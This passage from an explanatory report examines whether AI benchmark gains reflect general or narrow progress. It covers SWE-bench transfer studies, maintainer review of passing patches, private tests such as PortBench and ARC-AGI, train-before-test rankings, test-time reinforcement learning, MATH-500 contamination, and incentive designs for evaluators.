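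These results are the clearest recent evidence of narrow gains. They apply to fairly small open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers trained them mainly for one kind of task, whereas large companies train on many kinds of work at once. Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent leading models have improved at many coding tasks, and they consider gains across a wide range of benchmarks better evidence of general progress.

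*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports the opposite result from similar training. After learning to resolve software issues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 61.4 to 90.5 percent on HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python problems, and the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 66.8 to 76.3 percent. Scores also improved on all three mathematics benchmarks, although the training included no explicit mathematical data. They hardly changed on MMLU and rose only slightly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The researchers think that debugging teaches a model to plan and break down problems but doesn't teach it facts.

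If this interpretation is right, training for SWE-bench can build skills that carry over. The starting models may offer another explanation. Most of those in the study by Shibaev and colleagues had already learned to write code on request. daVinci-Env compared its trained models with "base" versions, which may have lacked that practice, so many kinds of fine-tuning might have raised their scores. Oddly, the larger model also finished 14 points behind the smaller one on HumanEval, which suggests that the scores reflect more than programming ability.

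Like the earlier fine-tuning experiments, the two studies do not settle whether benchmark gains carry over to other work. In those earlier experiments, gains on MuSR did not carry over to other benchmarks, but training on rewritten MBPP exercises also improved results on HumanEval. Transfer seems to depend on the training data and on what the model could already do.

### Patches that maintainers would accept

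A patch may pass hidden tests but ignore a project's conventions or be hard to read. So for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review patches for three of the SWE-bench projects. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it into the project.

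The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though the projects had accepted them all. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent counts as 50 percent.

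Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' results were on average 24 points lower than the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and the maintainers objected to the code quality of others.

The tests and the maintainers judged the same patches, so this gap comes from what each kind of grading takes into account, not from copied items, a different setup or harder problems. METR also stresses that the models had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the benchmark gains are meaningless or that they are limited to the benchmark.

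A gap that grew over time would be better evidence of narrowing. If developers trained their models only to pass tests, the automatic scores should rise faster than the quality that maintainers care about. METR found that the maintainers' results rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. When METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, METR estimated that the maintainers' results rose faster than the automatic scores.

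The reasons for rejection are also some evidence against narrowing. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure, so Anthropic's changes improved more than the benchmark score. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models, so developers may differ in how much attention they give it. METR studied only five models, and newer ones could behave differently.

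The software around a model also affects how well its benchmark score predicts its usefulness. In February 2026, Epoch AI, the research group whose runs supplied METR's patches, improved the agent software, working environments and token limits it uses for Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly as a result, though the models had not changed. Marie, who found the conflicting scores for Claude Opus 5, also notes that the developers of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on code, raised GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 10.7 points in the same way.

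That gain is about as large as the drops Chen and colleagues found when they disguised the code. A user whose results are ten points below the published score therefore can't tell whether the developer trained for the benchmark or tested with better software.

### Published and unpublished tests

An evaluator can avoid the differences in setup by testing several companies' models itself, on both published benchmarks and private tests. If one company has prepared its models for the published benchmarks more intensively than its competitors have, its models should do worse relative to theirs on the private tests than on the published ones.

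CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such a comparison when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Two of its nine benchmarks were unpublished. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles unrelated to the school science benchmark ARC. Only a few outside parties may have seen these puzzles. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

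| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| **Unpublished** | | | | |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |

DeepSeek's own report puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, then two months old. CAISI considers it closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro is about 200 points behind Opus 4.6, so its odds of solving a given task are about a third of Opus 4.6's.

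DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but trailed it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 16 on PortBench. These results do not by themselves show that DeepSeek trained for the published tests, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows the same pattern in software engineering. It is one point behind V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and three points behind on PortBench, so it lost slightly more ground than the Chinese model did.

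PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly than SWE-bench Verified does. It ranks the four models in the same order, but their scores span 37 points instead of 8. Scores on Verified have little room to spread out at the top because many of its problems have faulty tests, and copied items could also raise the weaker models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower on PortBench than on Verified, while its GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower. If OpenAI prepared both models for SWE-bench in similar ways, the size of the drop depends more on a model's strength than on its developer's practices.

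The choice of benchmarks can also explain why DeepSeek's report is more favourable than CAISI's. A company can report the tests on which its model does well, even if it never trained for them. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the comparison, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its evaluation supports the claim that DeepSeek's published results overstate how well V4 Pro compares with its American rivals. The evaluation does not establish that training for the benchmarks caused this, so it can't show whether any of DeepSeek's gains are empty or narrow.

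GPT-5.5's score of 78 percent on PortBench is evidence that the best models can do more than published benchmarks test. The model can't have memorized the items, and OpenAI couldn't have built practice tasks to match the benchmark, because CAISI had not released its details. OpenAI may have trained the model to translate programs, but that is a common programming job, so the training would have served a purpose beyond a benchmark. PortBench is a well-defined task with automatic scoring, so the result doesn't extend to work that is less clearly defined or harder to score.

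The ARC-AGI-2 scores are harder to interpret. The puzzles are private, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them, but the type of puzzle is public, and a developer can generate any number of similar ones for practice. GPT-5.5's 79 percent could reflect a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, or skill at this one kind of puzzle. Similarly, DeepSeek's model may have scored lower than Anthropic's because it reasons less well, or because DeepSeek spent less effort on ARC puzzles. Testing the models on a type of puzzle new to all the developers would help decide between these explanations.

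## Whether equal preparation removes the differences between models

A type of task that is new to every developer is hard to find and doesn't stay new for long. Equal preparation instead makes every model familiar with the task before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this removed the lead of newer models over older ones on two benchmarks. Later studies examined whether it also makes results from different benchmarks agree, and whether it removes the lead of models trained to reason.

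### Rankings of 61 models

Which of two models is better often depends on the benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether unequal preparation is the reason. They took 61 open models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

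To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Its average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 in direct evaluation, 0.61 with five solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, and 0.76 after equal preparation. Equal preparation improved agreement for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders before the preparation and 220 after it.

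The largest change was on NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer options. In direct evaluation, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it ranked 14th. Qwen1.5-14B probably ranked low at first because its answers weren't in the short form that the grader required, not because it had learned fewer facts than the smaller model.

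Equal preparation also made the pattern of scores simpler. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In direct evaluation, the best combination accounted for 70 percent of the variation and the second best for 13 percent. After equal preparation, the figures were 86 and 7 percent. Among the Qwen models alone, the first figure rose from 74 to 93 percent. So the models still differ in strength after equal preparation, but mostly along one line, and a model's position on that line correlates with the compute used to pretrain it. It is less clear what the line represents. Zhang (2026) says in the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that data quality, architecture and training methods all play a role, and calls the question open.

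### Models of similar size

Much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones. The table gives the average τ for some groups of models.

| Models compared | Direct evaluation | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

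The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. After preparation, they rank in the same order on nearly every benchmark. The Yi models took similar amounts of compute to train, and preparation hardly made their rankings more consistent. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within a size group, because size is the main source of differences in the models' scores. Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise, since models of the same size tend to have similar scores.

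People usually choose between models of similar cost. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a Kendall's τ of 0.28 after equal preparation means that two benchmarks put about 64 percent of model pairs in the same order, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. One benchmark is therefore still a poor guide to how models of similar cost will rank on another.

The selection of benchmarks may also have affected the averages. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, and this omission probably favours their method. They also left out one whose direct ranking conflicted with those of nearly all the others, which makes direct evaluation look better.

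Practice may also let other models catch up with one that has a real specialty, as in the example of the mathematics textbooks. The rankings would then agree better, but the evaluator would no longer see a useful difference between the models.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by ranking the base models, before any fine-tuning, by their perplexity on writing from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a τ of 0.78, which is good evidence that the common order largely existed before fine-tuning. It is little evidence about specialties, because perplexity on general text wouldn't detect them. The agreement was also much weaker for instruction-tuned models, where τ was 0.51.

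### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, so an evaluator who wants to train models for them has to choose data from elsewhere. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, separately on a thousand examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If every model were trained on the same data, the gaps between models might vary less than the scores. The gaps would still vary if some datasets suited some models better than others, but results from a single model can't show how often that happens.

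Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no labelled data. It has two stages of reinforcement learning, followed by the test:

1. The model answers one question with a known answer, 32 times per step, and the training makes the correct attempts more likely. This teaches it what kind of answer the task requires.
2. The model answers the test questions themselves, again 32 times each. The evaluator doesn't use the answer key. The most common final answer counts as correct, and the training makes attempts that agree with it more likely.
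3. The evaluator scores the model on the same questions, now with the answer key, and averages over 32 attempts.

In the problem about Janet's ducks, if 20 of the 32 attempts end in $18 and the rest are spread across other answers, the training favours $18. If most attempts fail to subtract the eggs she bakes with and end in $26, the training favours that mistake. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a small Qwen model answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its most frequent answers were generally correct and its rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either.

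The labelled example matters most when the task is unfamiliar. On a benchmark of patient records with four possible diagnoses, Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 percent of the time, so its answers nearly always agreed with each other, but only 25 percent were correct. With one labelled case per diagnosis, the full method worked well on other models. It raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model from Google, from 69.4 to 86 percent, though the four labelled cases are unlikely to have taught the model much medicine.

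### The lead of models trained to reason

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with variants that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the variants led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After every model went through both stages, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several variants. Gaps were also small across four mathematics benchmarks and for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

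DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead, which shows that Wang and Heckel's procedure doesn't remove every difference between models. The model's developers had trained it on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning in a way that alignment to the task doesn't match. The procedure may even understate that lead, because models of this type tend to reason at length and the evaluators cut answers off at 3,072 tokens.

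The initial 27-point lead is uncertain because Wang and Heckel took the direct scores from other researchers' papers but measured the later scores themselves, so the test setup changed along with the preparation. For example, the score of a Llama base model with three billion parameters rose from 0.6 to 40.5 percent on MATH500, while its fine-tuned variant fell from 50.0 to 46.3. The score of 0.6 suggests that the base model produced hardly any gradable answers. But practice should not have made the variant worse, and the different setup may explain its drop. Measuring the direct scores under Wang and Heckel's own settings would show how much of the lead the preparation removed.

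The second stage may raise scores by making a model more consistent. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 32 attempts, its average on that problem is 62.5 percent. Training it to give its majority answer every time raises the average to 100 percent, though the model has learned no new mathematics. Fine-tuned variants that are already consistent have less to gain, so the gap closes. Wang and Heckel would attribute the original gap to task familiarity, but the variant's advantage was real for someone who asks a question only once, because that person is better off with a model that is right every time.

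### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Equal preparation measures ability fairly if it reveals what a model could already do, but models may have learned some mathematics from GSM8K's large training set. Wang and Heckel's method has the advantage of using only one labelled example, which contains far less information.

Some evidence for the revealing view involves no training by the evaluator. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of the chat template, the markers that developers put around a user's message. A base model has not been trained with these markers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without them. Reinforcement learning with the template largely brought the model back to that level, so much of the apparent gain came from adjusting to the template.

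Another approach is to grade the same answers twice. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that were trained on math problems and then also scored higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Graders for such models often look for the final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical notation. On one science question, both the base model and the trained model correctly answered B, but the base model wrote it in a sentence and got no credit from a grader that read only the box. Over 500 such questions, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points with this grader and 9.8 with one that also read answers in the text.

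Across three benchmarks and four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, 82 percent of the reported gain disappeared in this way. When language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the answers, the figure was 77 percent. Lyu chose which graders to apply to which benchmarks, so the result doesn't measure how much of any published score is wrong. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format.

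The box also explains very little of the difference on MATH-500 and GSM8K, because both the base and the trained models already used it for nearly every answer that Lyu's program could read. One of Lyu's pairs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo variant, also appears in Wang and Heckel's comparison. Knowing where to put the answer therefore explains gains on multiple-choice tests well, but the lead on competition mathematics needs another explanation, such as the template or greater consistency.

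In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a model on strings of random tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. Although neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, the model's final accuracy depended heavily on whether instructions for solving a mathematical problem accompanied the random string. The researchers' explanation is that the instructions prompt useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates reinforce it. If so, training can raise a model's score a long way without teaching it the task.

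### Had Qwen seen the questions?

The gains from such training may not reflect skill. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had memorized the problems and that almost any training helped it recall them.

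Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 60 percent of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 0% | 0% |
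| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. A model that hasn't read a problem's question can solve it only by luck or by recalling the rest. The contrast with the newer benchmarks makes it very likely that Qwen's training data contained a large part of MATH-500.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains the effect of random rewards, on the grounds that the problems it used for reinforcement learning aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This does little to weaken the evidence from the truncated problems, because it concerns the reinforcement learning problems rather than the test problems, and the list of sources may be incomplete.

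It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from memory. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, trained Qwen on them, and found that only correct rewards helped reliably, but long sums are a narrow substitute for competition mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* lists two rival explanations, the model's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code and its general strength, and leaves the question open. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, as would be expected if they came from memory.

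The fine-tuned variants started from the same base model, so they inherited the same memorized answers. Contamination therefore can't explain their original 27-point lead unless fine-tuning made those answers easier to use, but it could explain why the lead disappeared. If preparation lets every model recall the answers to half of the problems, a real difference in reasoning can show up only on the other half, so equal scores on MATH500 would be weak evidence of equal reasoning.

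As their main safeguard, Wang and Heckel ran the second stage on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. This makes it unlikely that the model simply overfit the test questions during the evaluation. But Qwen could still have seen both halves in pretraining, which would make them equally easy to recall. As in the MuSR experiments, testing on a held-out half also can't show whether the gain extends beyond the benchmark.

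Their results on other tests are more useful. The gaps were also small on benchmarks that included AIME 2025, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of memorized problems, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and so can reveal only large differences. The gap between the Llama models also shrank, from 49.4 to 5.8 points, and Wu and colleagues found that a related Llama model had memorized little of MATH-500. However, the name of the Llama base model in this comparison suggests that it had extra training on mathematical questions, which might have included some of the test problems. These results make it unlikely that memorization alone closed the gaps, but they don't establish that the base models reason as well as the variants. Repeating the comparison on a larger set of new problems would be a much better test.

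### Models and uses that preparation can't cover

Zhang and colleagues think a company is at fault if it doesn't let outsiders fine-tune its models. Even where a company offers fine-tuning, Wang and Heckel's method would require sending it the test questions, which could spoil a private benchmark.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for short questions than for agent tasks. For a very small model on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long, and supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save money by running fewer benchmarks, because rankings carry over across benchmarks. But this is risky because the rankings show low agreement among models of similar size.

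In Wang and Heckel's main experiments, the second stage ran for 300 steps, each with four questions and 32 attempts per question, for a total of 38,400 attempts per model. If each attempt were a ten-minute agent task, that would be 6,400 hours of work before the test began. The method's majority voting suits tasks with a short final answer. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so agreement is a poor guide to whether code is right, and Wang and Heckel say their method isn't suited to code. They haven't tried the method on agent tasks.

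Finally, equal preparation is designed to measure how well each model responds to training, which should matter to a hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records, but many people use a model as the company supplies it. A programmer who pays for a commercial assistant gets a model with only the practice its developer gave it. If one developer trained its model to fix bugs and another didn't, the difference matters to the programmer even if a few hours of fine-tuning would remove it. Zhang accepts this, and describes the question behind the prepared test as "who learns this best". Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the test alongside direct evaluation, which remains the better guide to how a model will perform without further training.

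## Whether evaluators can make narrowing unprofitable

Developers benefit from preparing for a benchmark as long as people compare models in the form they were released. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think evaluators have to accept this and can only correct for it afterwards. Other researchers want to change the tests so that narrow preparation no longer gives developers an advantage. Their proposals work in different ways, and a developer could respond to each of them.

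### Secret items

Keeping test items private stops developers from training on them. An evaluator can also use private items to detect systems that fit the published ones too closely. For its 2024 leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, compared scores on 400 published puzzles with scores on 100 unpublished ones and treated a gap of more than ten points as overfitting. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the leading system scored 58.5 percent on the published puzzles and 53.6 percent on the unpublished ones, while the runner-up scored 62.8 and 47.5 percent.

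Secret items don't stop a developer from practising on puzzles of the same kind. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The format is public and answers are easy to check. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes a simple way to exploit this, in which a developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass a check, trains on the reasoning and repeats the cycle, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition used synthetic puzzles with a model of only four billion parameters and solved 24 percent of the private items.

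Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that commercial models have also become fitted to this type of puzzle, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence is from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this raised its score.

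Secrecy is also hard to maintain. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the items to the company's servers, so the foundation calls the items it uses for this "semi-private". It keeps a separate, fully private set for competition entries, which run without internet access, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes, which is a serious drawback given how many faulty tests reviewers found in SWE-bench.

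### Secret kinds of task

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, keeps more than individual items secret. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the earlier games in the set. As a practical check, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

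People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) later reported near-perfect results on the 25 published games. But the researchers did not test their agents on the unpublished games, and two of their models came out after the published games and may have been trained on material about them.

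Developers could practice for this test too. The official games are unpublished, but the grid, the controls and the division into levels are public, so a developer could generate thousands of games in the same style. If the games are as different as the designers intended, such practice would have to teach a model to explore unfamiliar situations, which is a fairly general skill.

This kind of evaluation is expensive. The foundation set up its own game studio, wrote its own game engine and tested the games on outside volunteers or paid players before accepting them. Its designers often found it harder to invent games than to program them. The foundation, which has sponsors, also paid the API fees for verifying high scores in 2024 and offered a million dollars in prizes in 2025. Another example is PortBench, the unpublished programming test on which CAISI found wide gaps between models, which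 the US government pays for.

### Choosing tasks at random

An evaluator that can't invent a new kind of task for every test can still keep developers guessing about which task it will use. In the two-task example, suppose that the evaluator tosses a coin after training to decide which task to test. The developer's expected score is

½(g + s) + ½g = g + s/2

This is the same as when the benchmark gives each task half the weight. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average result, therefore chooses g = 1 and s = 0, and performance is 1 on both tasks. A cautious developer has even less reason to specialize, because specific training would make its score depend on the coin. But if only first place is rewarded, a weaker developer might gamble on one task.

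The coin toss creates the same incentive as testing both tasks, with half the testing. The effect is stronger with more tasks. If there are ten equally likely tasks and specific training exists for only one of them, a unit of that training adds a tenth of a point to the expected score. The developer would do specific training only if it were more than five times as productive.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator can test task 2. If it can't, and the developer knows this, the developer goes back to g = s = 2/3.

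The second assumption is that no efficient specific training exists for task 2. Suppose instead that both tasks have their own specific training, each unit of which raises performance on its task by 2. Each kind competes with general training as before, but the two don't compete with each other. The developer then does one unit of each and no general training. Its model scores 2 on whichever task comes up, but would score 0 on a third task that only general training improves.

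Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, extend the argument to cases where neither side knows every task that matters. If an evaluator publishes an incomplete set of tasks, they prove, the developer's best response can always turn out to be wrong for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, the developer trains for whatever it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is then at most

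4B · TV(μ, π)

- μ lists how much each task matters to society.
- π lists how likely the developer thinks each task is to be drawn.
- TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one list into the other.
- B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task.

Society's loss from a bad choice of model can't exceed B, so this guarantee adds no information once the distance reaches a quarter. It also depends entirely on what the developer believes. A company that expects the secret tasks to resemble the published ones will keep training for the published ones, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can't always measure such beliefs.

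Random selection also makes scores noisier. If an evaluator draws k of its N tasks, the variance of a model's average score is (σ²/k)·(N − k)/(N − 1), where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. If N is 100 and σ is 20 points, the average has a standard deviation of about 6 points over ten tasks and about 2.5 points over 40. As on Arena, luck tends to inflate the winner's score. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

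### Replacing tasks

Developers learn what an evaluator tests from each round of results. Truong and colleagues show that this weakens their guarantee, even if the developer's first guesses match society's priorities. Once the evaluator has revealed m of |F| possible tasks, the limit on the loss is 4B·m/(m + |F|). With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, this limit exceeds B after 14 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Revealing fewer tasks per round would preserve the guarantee for longer but make the scores noisier.

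To solve this problem, the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that it had neglected. New items of the same kinds aren't enough, because the developer is learning which kinds appear. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro. The loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its selection, but peaked and then fell when it did. The loss was largest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. The simulation gave each model a fixed capacity to divide among eight skills, so like the multitask model, it relies on the assumption that skills compete.

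In practice, evaluators replace benchmarks slowly. Stanford added only about 20 benchmarks to HELM, its large collection of evaluations, in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. The ARC Prize Foundation has moved faster, releasing the third version of ARC-AGI a year after the second. But each new version makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

### Wider coverage and different weights

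An evaluator with enough money can avoid the lottery by testing many tasks and publishing the list. This leaves fewer abilities unrewarded, though a developer can still prepare for each listed task with little effort. A shared list can also make developers more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that competitors normally have reasons to differentiate themselves, but that a common benchmark can lead them to invest in the same capabilities. The whole industry might then neglect any ability missing from the list.

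The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies how this choice affects manipulation, which it defines as training on the benchmark's own data and distinguishes from training on the test task. The paper treats a leaderboard as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a dataset has a fixed cost and moves the developer's model to the top of that dataset's ranking, while everything else stays the same. The developer tries to win without exceeding its budget, a problem election theorists call shift bribery.

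One of the rules they study is mean win rate, the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. They prove that the developer's problem is NP-hard under this rule, so no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because leaderboards are small enough for ordinary software to find the exact answer.

Gordienko and colleagues did so for two real leaderboards, one with 22 models on MMLU and one with 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They assumed that training on any dataset took the same resources and produced a perfect score on it. The table shows how many datasets the median model would have needed to train on to reach first place. Under pairwise majority, the winner has to equal or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

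| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Averages are easy to manipulate because a large gain on a few datasets can make up for weakness on the rest. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of ten points over 57 subjects, or 570 points in total. If it scores 60 percent on its weakest subjects, raising 15 of them to 100 percent adds 600 points, which is enough to take the lead. Under mean win rate, beating a rival by 40 points on a subject counts no more than beating it by one, so a developer has to target many more subjects.

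Strong models need to train on fewer datasets than the median model to reach first place. On MMLU, 14 percent of models could have reached first place by training on five or fewer subjects if the leaderboard used average scores, compared with 5 percent if it used mean win rate. But a model's win rate depends on which other models are included, which is partly why HELM's maintainers used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

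The assumption of perfect scores makes copying look easier than it is. But the figures probably overstate how hard it is to gain from training on the test task. All 57 MMLU subjects use the same format, so practice with lettered options can raise a model's score on every subject at once. The election model rules this out because it treats each subject as a voter who must be won over separately. Mean win rate should therefore discourage task training only if the tasks differ enough to need separate preparation.

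Evaluators can also give some items more weight than others, as Haupt and colleagues propose. A company might respond by trying to influence the weights. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this and finds that the incentive grows with the rewards for a high score and with how easily outsiders can influence the design. A company could get a similar result by helping to choose the benchmark's items. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how often companies do this.

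### Equal preparation as a deterrent

Zhang and colleagues recommend equal preparation because it makes rankings agree, but it might also discourage task training. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models companies whose rewards depend only on their rank. Each company has a model with a fixed underlying ability and can buy task training to raise its score. On an ordinary leaderboard, a company just below a rival might overtake it with a little training, which gives the rival a reason to respond.

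If overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth, the competition provably has no stable outcome (no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium). When evaluators first give every model the same training, further practice becomes less effective and overtaking becomes more expensive. With enough of this shared training, every company does best by adding no task training of its own.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt estimated the effect with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande. Without common preparation, 18 training steps of eight examples each would have changed the ranking. After 3,000 steps of preparation for every model, changing the ranking would have taken 384,668 steps. The second estimate is very uncertain because it extends fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the observed training.

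The models were also easy to tell apart, since each was at least twice as large as the next. Rivals at the top of a leaderboard may be almost equal, so overtaking one could remain easy. The estimate also assumes that companies train on the same kind of data as the evaluator, so a company with better practice data might still gain an advantage. And the method works only if companies let the evaluator train their models.

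### Disclosure of task training

Evaluators could also require developers to report how they prepared for the test. After the dispute over Llama 4, LMArena said it was updating its leaderboard policies, according to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). A rule that companies must identify customized models is fairly easy to enforce, because an evaluator can test the released model and compare its results with those of the submitted model.

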